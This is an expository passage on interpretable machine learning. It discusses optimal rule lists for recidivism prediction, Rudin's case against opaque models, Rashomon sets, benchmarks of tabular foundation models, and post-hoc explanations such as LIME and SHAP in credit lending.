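The news organisation ProPublica published records of people in Broward County, Florida, who had received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used the 6,907 complete records to see whether a transparent model could predict as well. The outcome was a new criminal charge within two years, which 46% of these people faced. Their program, CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), produced this model:

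1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

The researchers trained on nine-tenths of the records, tested on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every tenth had served as the test. Seven of the ten rounds gave essentially the list above. The other three gave a list with one more rule, for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three priors. (The version that Rudin prints has ages 21 to 23 in the second line.)

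On average, the lists were right for 66.5% of test cases and COMPAS for 66.0%, counting a medium or high COMPAS score (5 or above) as a prediction of a new charge. That difference is three or four people in a test group of about 690, and the accuracy of both models varied by more than that from round to round. Neither result is impressive, since predicting that nobody will face a new charge is right for 54% of cases.

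Angelino and colleagues also trained random forests, support vector machines and AdaBoost (a boosting method) on the same records as CORELS, and none was significantly more accurate than the rule list. This is stronger evidence than the tie with COMPAS that complexity doesn't improve accuracy here, because these models are opaque due to their complexity and were trained on the same records. COMPAS is secret rather than complex, and CORELS had the advantage of being trained on the same county's records.

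Given only age and prior offences, CORELS produced an even smaller model, with the same two rules in all ten rounds: predict a new charge for anyone with more than three priors, and for anyone under 25 with two or three. It was again about as accurate as COMPAS. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid got a similar result in 2018 with a logistic regression on the same two inputs. They also found that people with no special expertise predicted about as well as COMPAS. When Lin, Jung, Goel and Skeem repeated that experiment in 2020, people did about as well as the algorithms under the original conditions, but the algorithms did better under others, such as when participants did not learn after each case whether they had been right.

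ProPublica had accused COMPAS of racial bias because, among people who faced no new charge, black defendants had received medium or high scores more often than white defendants. The rule lists don't use race, but they err in the same direction. Angelino and colleagues point out that the black defendants in these records tended to be younger and had 4.4 past crimes on average, against 2.6 for white defendants. These differences don't make the rule lists fair, but anyone debating their fairness can see exactly which inputs produce the disparity.

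### How a program finds the best list

The Broward list looks like a rule of thumb that someone wrote down from experience. In fact it is the solution to a large search problem. CORELS looks for the list $d$ that minimises

$$R(d) = \text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda K$$

where $K$ is the number of rules and $\lambda$ is a penalty for each one. Here $\lambda$ was 0.005, so an extra rule had to correct at least 0.5% of the training cases, or about 31 people, to earn its place.

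The program had about 122 candidate conditions, such as being male and aged 18 to 20. Choosing five of them in order gives some 25 billion possible lists. Older methods such as CART, the tree-growing program that Breiman helped create, avoid searching them all by being greedy. They choose the split that looks best at each step and do not go back to check whether a different first split would have led to a better tree. The resulting tree may be worse than the best possible one, and there is no way to tell by how much.

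CORELS uses a technique known as branch and bound. It builds lists one rule at a time and remembers the best complete list so far. For every partial list it calculates

$$b = \text{share of all cases that the rules so far misclassify} + \lambda K$$

Later rules can't undo those mistakes, because each person gets the prediction of the first rule that fits them. Any longer list with the same beginning must therefore have an $R$ of at least $b$. Suppose the best list so far has an $R$ of 0.350, and a pair of opening rules misclassifies 34.5% of cases. Then $b = 0.345 + 0.010 = 0.355$, so the program can discard every list that begins with that pair. An opening with $b = 0.346$ is not worth extending either, since one more rule adds at least 0.005 to $b$.

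The program also saves time by keeping only the more accurate of any two partial lists that contain the same rules in a different order. Once it has extended or discarded every partial list, the best list it has found is provably optimal. The search took under a minute on the Broward data, according to Rudin. The same approach works for decision trees, with a penalty per leaf (an end point of the tree) instead of per rule.

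Such problems remain intractable in the worst case. But *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) reports that general-purpose solvers for one common family of them have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. *Sparse and Accurate Models Towards Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zhang, 2026) extends provably optimal trees to predicting quantities and survival times.

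The proof of optimality covers only the training data and the candidate conditions that people gave the program. Optimality also did not raise accuracy, since ordinary CART trees did about as well on the Broward records. But the proof lets a court know that there is no better short list of this kind to look for.

### Rudin's case against opaque models

Rudin thinks that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model when an equally accurate transparent one exists, and she suggests that this could be a legal requirement. She also suggests a weaker rule that anyone who introduces an opaque model must report how accurate transparent methods are on the same task.

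She first argues that it is a myth that transparency always requires giving up accuracy, at least for tables of data with meaningful inputs. She draws on her work on New York City's electricity grid, where her team predicted failures, including manhole fires, from messy records going back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. But power engineers could read the simpler models, and their comments helped the team correct the data and refine the problem, which improved predictions more than any change of algorithm had.

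Rudin also argues that people can't safely combine an opaque score with other information. COMPAS scores don't account for how serious the current charge is. Judges are supposed to factor that in themselves, but she suspects that many don't know this. With the three-rule list, a judge can see that the current charge is missing. The usual alternative, a separate explanation of the opaque model, may not accurately reflect how the model works. Finally, the company that sells a score profits from keeping the model secret, even though prisoners suffer from its mistakes.

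Defenders of secrecy reply that people would game a published formula, but that is a better argument for using inputs that courts can verify than for hiding the formula. Rudin answers that a well-designed score should improve only when the person really becomes a lower risk. But a defendant who knew how a questionnaire was scored could improve their score by lying, whereas nobody can easily lie about their age or criminal record.

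Rudin concedes that transparent models take more expert time and computing, and that a mandate applied too broadly could drive companies away from useful work. Her proposal is compatible with London's complaint about a "lethal prejudice" in favour of simple models, because it applies only when accuracy is equal. The harder problem is that a seller has little reason to look for a transparent rival to its own product. The weaker mandate handles this better because it requires the seller to look for one.

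### When a good simple model is likely to exist

A seller might fairly ask why it should search for a transparent equal that may not exist. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, give a partial answer that starts from an observation of Breiman's. He had noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and he named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. For a class of models $\mathcal F$, the *Rashomon set* is

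$$\hat R(\mathcal F,\theta)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \hat L(f)\le \hat L(\hat f)+\theta\}$$

Here $\hat L$ is the average error on the training data, $\hat f$ is the model with the lowest error, and $\theta$ is a small tolerance. If the best model is wrong for 33% of cases and $\theta$ is 0.01, the set contains every model in the class that is wrong for at most 34%. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of the class that belongs to the set.

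The argument compares a complex class with a simple class inside it, such as all linear formulas and those with only a few whole-number weights. Imagine that the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If a share $r$ of the complex models is good and there are $m$ simple models, then the chance that at least one simple model is good is about

$$1-(1-r)^m$$

With 500 simple models, the chance that at least one is good is over 99% if one complex model in a hundred is good, but only 5% if one in ten thousand is. A good simple model is therefore likely when the Rashomon set, the set of good models, is large.

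Semenova and colleagues admit that real simple models are not a random sample, so they replace the assumption of random sampling with two conditions. First, the simple models must be spread out well enough that, for every model in the Rashomon set, some simple model gives nearly the same outputs, within a distance $\delta$. Mathematicians have proved results of this kind for many pairs of classes. For example, a function with enough flat steps can approximate a smooth curve as closely as desired. Second, the error measure must be smooth, so that a small change in a model's outputs changes its error by at most $K$ times as much.

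The Rashomon set is a region in the space of all models. If a ball of radius $\delta$ fits inside this region, the simple model nearest to the ball's centre is also in the region and is therefore good. If several separate balls fit, there are at least that many good simple models.

Much of the result follows from the conditions alone. A simple model within $\delta$ of the best complex one adds at most $K\delta$ to the error, so if $K\delta$ is no larger than $\theta$, a good simple model exists whatever the Rashomon ratio is. The size of the Rashomon set matters when simple models are spread too thinly to meet that bound.

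The argument can fail in several ways. The simple models may all lie in one part of the space, far from the good ones. The smoothness condition does not hold for a plain count of mistakes, which is what CORELS minimises, because the count jumps when a prediction flips from yes to no. Another version of the theorem covers errors on new cases, but nobody can check its main assumption, which concerns the models' true error rates. And "simple" in these proofs means belonging to a smaller or less flexible class, so a polynomial of degree nine counts as simpler than one of degree ten even if people can't read it.

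Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard methods first. If the methods all reach about the same accuracy, the Rashomon set may well be large, and searching for a transparent model is worthwhile. The methods do reach about the same accuracy on the Broward records.

### Why noise helps simple models

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) try to explain why so many data sets on crime and health have large Rashomon sets. Their answer is noise in the outcomes. Whether someone reoffends, for example, depends partly on whether they find a job after prison, which nobody knows in advance. The argument has four steps:

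1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable. If a model is wrong with probability $e$, the variance of its error is $e(1-e)$. Flipping each outcome at random with probability $\rho$ raises the error rate to $e+\rho(1-2e)$. With $e=0.10$ and $\rho=0.20$, the error rate becomes 0.26 and the variance roughly doubles, from 0.09 to 0.19.
2. When errors vary more, a low error on the training data is a poorer guide to the error on new cases.
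3. An analyst who checks models on held-out data notices this and moves to a simpler class. On four data sets, the depth of CART tree that did best in such checks fell as the researchers added noise.
4. A larger share of the models in a simpler class is good. The researchers found this pattern in 19 data sets, using trees of different depths and linear models with different numbers of inputs. With so many good models to choose from, the analyst may find one that is simpler still.

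They also flipped up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 data sets while keeping the model class fixed at trees of depth four. On average, the number of trees in the Rashomon set grew.

The claim about accuracy depends on the third step, the tradeoff between bias and variance that Shmueli described. With enough records, a complex model can therefore predict better than a simple one even when outcomes are noisy. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets is mostly experimental, without tight theoretical bounds.

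Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, limits the argument to noisy problems. She accepts that enormous neural networks dominate image recognition and language, which she counts as free of noise. A photograph of a chair, for example, always contains a chair. But large networks can also do better on noisy problems. The next word of a sentence is often uncertain, yet they predict it far better than any simple model does. Aftershocks are noisy too, and Zhu's network still beat the US Geological Survey's formula.

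### Equally accurate models that disagree

When a Rashomon set is large, the prediction a person receives can depend on which model is used. For a 19-year-old man with no prior offences, the three-rule list predicts a new charge, while the two-rule list, which ignores sex, predicts none. Both lists are about as accurate as COMPAS.

Semenova and colleagues (2023) give a ceiling for how often the models in a Rashomon set can disagree about a case, on average:

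$$2\ell(1-\ell)+2\theta, \qquad \ell=\hat L(\hat f)+\theta$$

With a tolerance of 0.01, the ceiling is about 8% if the best model is wrong in 2% of cases, and about 47% if it is wrong in 33%. So noise, which helps simple models, also raises the ceiling on disagreement about individuals.

Models with similar accuracy can disagree about individuals much less than theory allows. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a logistic regression with 43 inputs that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. They assembled records of 17,542 releases and counted a person as reoffending only if a new sentence put them back in prison within five years. They avoided arrests because arrest rates often differ between groups. They then learned scoring formulas with whole-number weights, and required that progress in rehabilitation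 never raise a person's score. The new formulas were more accurate than RisCanvi. Many had different weights but similar accuracy, and they agreed about individuals much more often than in the theoretical worst case.

Singh and Castillo propose resolving the remaining disagreements by giving each inmate the lowest risk that any of the models assigns. This removes the arbitrariness in the inmate's favour, but the policy flags someone as high-risk only if every model does, so it must miss at least as many future reoffenders as any single model in the group. Outside auditors had already found that RisCanvi missed many future reoffenders.

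Equally good models can also differ in which inputs matter to their predictions. In *CASHomon Sets*, Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026) collect good models from several model classes at once, whereas earlier methods mostly handled one. Training every candidate would take too long, so their program trains a few and estimates the error of each of the others, with a margin of uncertainty. It then trains the candidate that would best clarify which models belong in the set. Ewald and colleagues found that an input's importance can vary substantially from one class to another. So the two-rule list doesn't show that sex has no bearing on reoffending. Rudin herself recommends studying causes with methods that don't depend on any single model.

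### Who gets the opaque decision

Some researchers combine the two kinds of model. A hybrid applies a few rules to the people they cover and passes everyone else to an opaque model. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, reproduce one that an earlier team trained on the Broward data:

1. If the person is 30 or older with no priors, predict no new charge.
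2. Otherwise, if the person is 24 to 30 with more than five priors, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person is 30 or older with one to three priors, predict no new charge.
4. Otherwise, use a random forest.

Nobody under 24 ever gets a readable decision from this model.

Jabbar Zare and colleagues trained thousands of hybrids with four methods on three data sets to see how common such gaps are. Among models of nearly equal accuracy, they compared the share of each group that the rules covered. The gaps were usually widest when the rules handled between a quarter and three-quarters of all cases. In some settings, the rules decided almost every case in one group while the forest decided almost every case in another. On the Broward data, the rules in hybrids trained with HyRS, one of the four methods, generally covered a smaller share of African-American defendants than of other groups.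 Whether a person got a readable decision also depended partly on chance, since one hybrid could give a readable decision and another, just as accurate, could give the same person an opaque one.

The researchers then changed two of the training methods so that coverage could differ between groups by at most five percentage points in the training data. Gaps in the test data also shrank, accuracy hardly changed, and the rule lists grew only slightly. The limit had no clear effect on the arbitrary treatment of individuals. For the Broward data, a court could address these problems more directly by using a complete rule list for everyone. Angelino and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between such a list and a random forest, so a hybrid would deny the youngest defendants readable decisions for no measurable gain.

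## Accuracy on hundreds of data tables

A transparent model did as well as the opaque ones on the pneumonia and Broward records, but those are only two tables. Several research groups have made the same kind of comparison on dozens or hundreds of tables. At the start of 2025, transparent models still seemed to be as accurate as opaque ones, or nearly so. Since then, a new type of opaque model has been clearly more accurate on most ordinary tables.

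Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, tested seven kinds of additive model against seven commonly used machine-learning methods on 20 tables. They made 68,500 runs, about 245 for each method on each table, so that every method got a fair search for good settings. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on data of this kind. The lack of a strict trade-off is evidence against the belief that only opaque models can be accurate, but opaque models could still be somewhat better on average, and 20 tables are not many for measuring a small average difference.

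*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* covers 216 tables but compares transparent methods only with one another, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by choosing them over opaque ones. The researchers ran nine methods on 137 tables with numerical outcomes and seven on 79 tables with yes-or-no outcomes. For numerical outcomes, the ranking was stable, with EBMs and symbolic regression (a search over formulas for a short equation that fits the data) at the top. Properties of a table, such as how linear it is, reliably predicted which method would do better. For yes-or-no outcomes, the ranking varied from table to table, and the same properties were little help in predicting it. Someone who wants a transparent model of house prices can therefore start with an EBM, but to predict loan defaults they should try several methods.

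### Models trained on invented tables

The methods so far learn each table from scratch. A *tabular foundation model* is a neural network that its developers train once, on millions of artificial tables, and that can then make predictions for a new table without further training. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, describe how they made one:

1. A program draws a random diagram of causes and effects, and picks a random function to link each quantity to its causes.
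2. It uses the diagram to generate rows of data. Some of the quantities become columns, one becomes the outcome, and the rest stay hidden.
3. The network receives most of the rows complete and the others without their outcomes. It predicts the missing outcomes, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the errors.

The published training schedule has 550,000 steps with 64 invented tables in each, or about 35 million tables in total. To use the trained network, a hospital would enter the records of its past patients and a new patient as a single input. The network would then make its prediction in one pass, without any change to its weights.

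Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes one of the strongest of these models. For yes-or-no outcomes its last step is, in outline, a weighted vote among the training rows:

$$\hat p(x)=\sum_i a_i(x)\,y_i$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the outcome occurred in row $i$ and 0 if it did not. The weights $a_i(x)$ add up to 1 and are larger for rows that the network treats as relevant to the new case $x$. In principle, then, someone could list the past patients who counted most towards a prediction. They still couldn't follow why those patients counted, because the weights come out of a network with 220 million adjustable numbers. Cheng and colleagues cite a study of the internal workings of such models, by Biloš and others, which found that differently built networks reach similar accuracy and all finish with a simple comparison of this sort. (Prior Labs also sells a more accurate version whose details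 it keeps secret, so that one is opaque in both senses.)

The invented tables act as a Bayesian prior, a set of assumptions about what real tables tend to look like. When Cheng and colleagues improved only the invented tables, the network's rating for numerical outcomes rose by 228 points on the scale explained below. Changes to the network's design added another 108. A good prior should help most on small tables, where a model that starts from scratch has too few rows to tell pattern from noise.

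### How large the gap is

The best-known comparison of these models is TabArena, a leaderboard that its organisers keep up to date. To build it, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) went through 1,053 data sets from earlier benchmarks by hand and kept 51. The others were duplicates, very small, converted from images, or otherwise unsuitable.

The ratings work like those of chess players. For each pair of models the organisers record which had the lower error on each table, and they fit ratings $R$ so that a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

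$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

An untuned random forest has a rating of 1,000 by definition. A second measure, the error gap, is the share of its error that a model would have to lose to match the best model on that table:

$$\text{error gap}=\frac{\text{error}-\text{lowest error}}{\text{error}}$$

The organisers average this over the tables. With yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUC. These were the standings in October 2026, as Cheng and colleagues give them, with the expected win rates worked out from the ratings:

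| Model | Rating | Expected wins against the EBM | Average error gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear models, tuned and ensembled | 988 | 18% | 33.8% |
| EBM, tuned and ensembled | 1,254 | – | 20.6% |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 1,410 | 71% | 17.1% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,859 | 97% | 7.6% |
| LimiX-2 | 1,948 | 98% | 3.3% |
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 98% | 4.4% |

LightGBM is a popular program for boosting decision trees, and the last three models are foundation models. "Tuned and ensembled" means that the organisers tried many settings and averaged the versions that worked best together. The ensembled result slightly overstates the EBM's accuracy as a readable model, since people would rather read one set of curves than a blend of several. With tuning but no ensembling, the EBM has a rating of 1,220 and an error gap of 21.2%.

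The EBM is expected to beat LightGBM on about three tables in ten and Kumo-Tabular on about one of the 51. These rates come from ratings fitted to all the results at once, so they can differ noticeably from the actual rate for a particular pair. For example, the ratings predict that TabAbax would beat the model it was built on 66% of the time, but it did so on 78% of the tables.

On the first leaderboard, in 2025, the top-rated model was RealMLP, a neural network that starts from scratch on each table. The EBM would have beaten it on about one table in six. The average error gaps were 6.4% for RealMLP and 14.4% for the EBM, which implies that moving from the EBM to RealMLP would have removed about 9% of the error. The same calculation for October 2026 gives about 17%. (Both figures are rough, because averages of ratios don't divide exactly. The organisers also identify the best model on each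 table after the fact, now from 99 entries, so part of every gap is luck.) LightGBM's lead over the EBM, calculated the same way, is only a few percent. So the earlier finding that transparency sacrifices little or no accuracy was about right for the opaque models of the time, and foundation models have roughly doubled the loss on these tables.

Rudin's proposed ban on opaque models would therefore apply less often, since it covers only cases where a transparent model is equally accurate. Her milder reporting rule makes more sense than before, because the accuracy lost by using a transparent model now varies so much from table to table.

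### Frequent wins and small wins

The ratings don't reflect the size of a win. Erickson and colleagues published the 2025 scores for each table. On a diabetes table with 768 people, the EBM had an AUC of 0.840 and the best model, an early TabPFN, had 0.844. This means that out of 1,000 pairs of one person with diabetes and one without, the EBM would rank 160 the wrong way round and the best model 156. The ratings count this as a full loss for the EBM, though the best model makes only 2.5% fewer errors. A model that beat another by this margin on every table would be rated far higher, even though the practical difference would be small.

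The error gap can mislead in the other direction, by making a small difference between very good models look large. On a table of about 130,000 airline passengers, the EBM predicted who was satisfied with an AUC of 0.986, and the best single models had 0.995. Out of 1,000 pairs of one satisfied and one unsatisfied passenger, the EBM gets 14 wrong and the best single models get 5 wrong, which is an error gap of 64%.

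Some of the losses are large. On a table that uses five inputs to predict the noise wing sections make in a wind tunnel, the EBM's typical error was 1.94 decibels, against 1.07 for the early TabPFN. This is probably because the noise depends on several inputs acting together, while an EBM has terms only for single inputs and pairs. On another table, about health insurance costs, the EBM had the lowest error of any single model.

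Overall, the EBM does worse with numerical outcomes than with categories. In the October standings, it trails LightGBM by 114 points on yes-or-no and other category outcomes and by 365 on numerical ones, where LightGBM should win about nine times in ten. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* consistently ranks EBMs among the best transparent models for numerical outcomes, but they also lose to opaque models most often on these outcomes. However, TabArena has only 13 tables with numerical outcomes, and the EBM's rating on them could plausibly be almost 200 points lower than reported.

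### Less tidy tables

TabArena splits every table at random into training rows and test rows. This suits a bank that wants to investigate past transactions for fraud. To stop fraud as it happens, though, the bank needs a model that works on future transactions, so it should train on earlier ones and test on later ones. Erickson and colleagues left out all tables that need a split by time, along with those where the model has to work for a new group, such as a hospital that isn't in the training data. This removed 68 of the 119 tables that had passed every other check, so the leaderboard doesn't represent these kinds of tasks.

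Many of the same researchers built a second benchmark, BeyondArena, to fill this gap, and described it in *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026). They collected 142 tables with about a hundred to a million training rows and split each one as its real use would require. In June 2026 foundation models were clearly the best choice on half of the tables and tied for best on another fifth. They fell behind tuned conventional models on tables with more than 100,000 training rows and on tables split by group. They also seemed to do badly on tables split by date, but 57% of those were very large, and the effect of time was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for size.

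The way a table is split can change how the models rank. When Purucker and colleagues split two of the grouped tables at random instead, the ranking changed substantially.

Newer foundation models have narrowed the remaining gaps. By October, Kumo-Tabular led BeyondArena with a rating of 1,429, against 1,225 for the best conventional method, a tuned RealMLP. BeyondArena fixes the rating of an untuned XGBoost, another boosting program, at 1,000, so its ratings aren't comparable with TabArena's. Prior Labs reports that tuned neural networks still beat TabPFN-3.5 on grouped, time-ordered and very large tables, but that TabPFN-3.5 matches the best of them on grouped and time-ordered tables of up to 100,000 rows. The comparison on grouped tables was slightly uneven, because Prior Labs gave its own model a column showing which group some rows belonged to, which the benchmark's standard procedure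 removes. Several of BeyondArena's creators also work for Prior Labs.

BeyondArena provides little evidence about transparency, since linear models are the only transparent ones in it. A tuned linear model should beat tuned LightGBM on about one of its tables in five, compared with one in twelve on TabArena's tidier tables. Simple models may suffer less when conditions change, or the untidy tables may just produce noisier results, which would pull all the ratings closer together. No one has entered an EBM yet, so we can only guess how much accuracy it would lose on such data.

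### What a fixed table cannot measure

Even a test on later data covers only changes that have already happened. If a hospital starts treating asthmatics differently because of a model's predictions, tables collected before then won't reflect that change.

Benchmarks also test every model on the same fixed data. Erickson and colleagues say that reworking the inputs could improve predictions and change the ranking. This matters for transparent models because much of their value may come from what people notice and fix when they read them. Rudin's power engineers and the readers of the pneumonia graphs both found faults in the data this way, and benchmark scores don't measure that. But this is a stronger reason to fit a readable model at some stage than to use it for the final predictions, because an analyst could clean the table with the help of an EBM and then give the cleaned version to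 a foundation model.

The two can also work together in the opposite order. In *distillation*, an analyst trains a small model to imitate a large one's predictions instead of the recorded outcomes. An EBM trained this way would have less noisy data, because the foundation model's predictions are smoother than real outcomes, and the analyst could produce as many as needed. This can reduce the variance term in the formula for expected error. It can't remove the bias that comes from adding up curves and pair terms, so it is more likely to help on a small, noisy table than on the wing sections, where the missing interactions are probably the problem. The EBM would also learn any misleading patterns the large model had learned, such as a low risk for asthmatics, though people could then see them in its graphs.

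Finally, the scores don't reflect how serious each error is. The AUC counts every wrongly ranked pair equally, whether the mistake sends a dying patient home or keeps a healthy one in hospital overnight. It also doesn't measure how much a difference in accuracy matters in practice. On a table of 150,000 borrowers, the EBM had an AUC of 0.865 for predicting serious payment trouble, and the best models had 0.867. A lender with millions of customers might earn significantly more with the better models, if it could still give rejected applicants a truthful reason.

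## Credit decisions: explaining an opaque model after the fact

A bank that refuses someone a loan often has a legal duty to give reasons. If its model is transparent, the bank can take the reasons from the calculation. If the model is opaque, the bank has to rely on a post-hoc explanation, and the applicant can't tell whether that explanation reflects how the model produced the result.

*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes notices that a customer of a large credit rating agency might see. In one, the agency praises the customer for using less than 30% of their available credit and adds that lower is better. In another, it warns that having fewer than five open accounts can look risky. The customer could satisfy both by opening an account and leaving it unused, but they can't work out whether that would help because the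 agency's formula is secret.

### The FICO challenge

In 2018 FICO, the company behind the main American credit score, held a public competition on explaining credit models. It released about 10,000 anonymised applications for home equity lines of credit, which let people borrow against the value of their house. Each application came with 23 facts from credit bureau records. Entrants had to predict accurately whether the person fell at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, as about half did, and to explain both the model as a whole and its individual predictions.

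Entrants could either train an opaque model and explain it afterwards or build a model that people could read. According to a popular account, We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, the competition called for a black box, and only one team broke the rules by submitting a transparent model. That team was Cynthia Rudin's, and its choice fits her general argument against explaining black boxes. But IBM also submitted a transparent model, which took first place in FICO's empirical evaluation, while Rudin's team won a separate recognition award.

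IBM's model had two rules with three conditions each. According to *AI Explainability 360* (2021), it was right in 72% of cases, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. FICO judged the entries by showing data scientists the explanations without the predictions and asking them to work out what the model had predicted. This test favors models that a person can easily simulate, such as IBM's two short rules.

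Rudin's team sorted the inputs into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history. Each group has a small additive model that estimates the risk of default from that group's inputs alone, and a second layer combines the ten estimates:

$$r_k=\sigma\Big(b_k+\sum_{p\in \text{group }k} f_p(x_p)\Big),\qquad r=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_{k=1}^{10}\alpha_k r_k\Big)$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability, $b_k$ and $b$ are constants, and $\alpha_k$ is the weight on group $k$. Each curve $f_p$ is a step function. For an input called the external risk estimate, where low values are bad, the model adds 0.782 points if the value is below 64, another 0.748 if it is below 71, another 0.595 if it is below 76 and another 0.768 if it is below 81. It also subtracts 1.094 points from every applicant who has a value. An applicant with a value of 33 is below all four thresholds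 and so gets a total of 1.799 points.

The training method doesn't allow negative points for any of the four steps, so a worse value cannot lower the predicted risk. Lenders need this property, called monotonicity, because without it a model might penalise someone for having a longer credit history, and the lender would have to give that as a reason.

The team compared its model with others by training on nine-tenths of the data and testing on the rest, ten times over:

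| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model (transparent) | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| XGBoost | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Best neural network | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |

The transparent model's lead over XGBoost and the neural network is much smaller than the variation between test groups, which was about two percentage points. The opaque models may also have been capable of higher accuracy. All the models in the table used thresholds the team had worked out for its own model. On the raw inputs, XGBoost was right only 70.9% of the time, even though it can find thresholds by itself, which suggests that it needed more tuning. Still, IBM also put the best accuracy at around 74%, so an opaque model probably had little to gain on these data.

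The transparent model also leaves one of its inputs unexplained. Chen and colleagues describe the external risk estimate as a consolidated version of other risk markers, so it is a score that someone else calculated. An applicant whose estimate is 33 can see exactly how many points it adds, but not why they received that estimate.

Choosing which reasons to report also takes some judgment, even with a readable model. For one demonstration applicant, with a predicted default risk of 95.2%, the team picked the two groups that added most to the risk and then the two largest factors in each. Two of the four reasons were that the average age of the applicant's accounts was at most 48 months and that it was at most 69 months. An applicant would reasonably count those as one reason.

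### LIME and SHAP

Lenders that use opaque models need another way to produce a list of reasons. The two best-known methods are LIME and SHAP, and both work on almost any model because they only require running it on inputs and recording the outputs.

Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in 2016. Its premise is that even a very complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case. The method works like this:

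1. Make many artificial variants of the applicant by changing some of the inputs.
2. Run the opaque model $f$ on each variant $z$.
3. Give each variant a weight $w(z)$, which is larger the more closely it resembles the applicant.
4. Fit a simple model $g$, usually a linear one with few inputs, by minimising

$$\sum_z w(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2$$

The weights in $g$ are the explanation, and they depend on how far the neighbourhood extends, which the user chooses. Suppose a model rejects everyone whose debts exceed 40% of their income, and an applicant's debts are 80% of theirs. If the variants range from 70% to 90%, the model rejects all of them, so $g$ is flat and debt gets a weight of zero, although debt is the only reason for the rejection. A neighbourhood that extends below 40% would give debt a large weight.

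SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, uses a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a team among its members. The members here are the inputs. Imagine revealing an applicant's inputs to the model one at a time, and noting how much each one changes the expected output. The change depends on what the model already knows, so the method averages over every possible order:

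$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, and $\phi_j$ is input $j$'s share. $v(S)$ is the model's expected output given only the inputs in $S$, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly those inputs come before $j$. The shares always add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the average output, which is useful to a lender because it accounts for every point of the score. With 23 inputs there are about 8.4 million sets $S$, so in practice programs approximate the sum or use shortcuts for particular types of model.

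### One refusal, two lists of reasons

The formula doesn't specify what to assume about the inputs treated as unknown. Suppose the model's output is 10 times the difference between an applicant's income and the average, and the data also contain an exact copy of income that the model doesn't use. (Real data often come close to this, for example when they include income from both a payslip and a tax return.) For an applicant whose income is one unit below average, the output is −10.

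One standard definition of $v(S)$ draws the unknown inputs at random from the data, regardless of the known ones. Another infers them from the known ones as well as it can. With two inputs, the formula gives income half of the change when it comes first and half of the change when it comes second:

$$\phi_{\text{income}}=\tfrac12\big[v(\text{income})-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(\text{both})-v(\text{copy})\big]$$

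Nothing is known at the start, so $v(\varnothing)$ is the average output, 0. The definitions differ only in what the model expects when it knows the copy alone:

| How to fill in unknown inputs | $v$(income) | $v$(copy) | $v$(both) | Income's share | Copy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | −10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| From the known inputs | −10 | −10 | −10 | −5 | −5 |

Now suppose that a short credit history, unrelated to income, took another 7 points off the same applicant's score. The main reason for the refusal is then low income under the first definition and the short credit history under the second. The choice of definition changes the reason given in the letter, even though the model and the decision are the same, and the applicant never sees that choice.

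Both definitions have a serious drawback. The first requires running the model on people who can't exist, because their income differs from its copy. That is harmless with this formula, but an opaque model may output almost anything for inputs unlike its training data. The second uses only people who could exist, but it attributes part of the prediction to an input the model doesn't use, which is hard to defend if the law requires the lender's actual reasons. A person who can read the model sees "10 times income" and doesn't need either definition.

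### How reliable are the explanations?

A lender could deliberately exploit the impossible people that LIME and SHAP create. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a model can discriminate when it scores real people but not when it scores these artificial cases, so that the explanations attribute its decisions to harmless inputs. Regulators therefore have good reason not to accept such explanations from a company as proof of fairness. The finding doesn't show how often an honest lender's explanations mislead.

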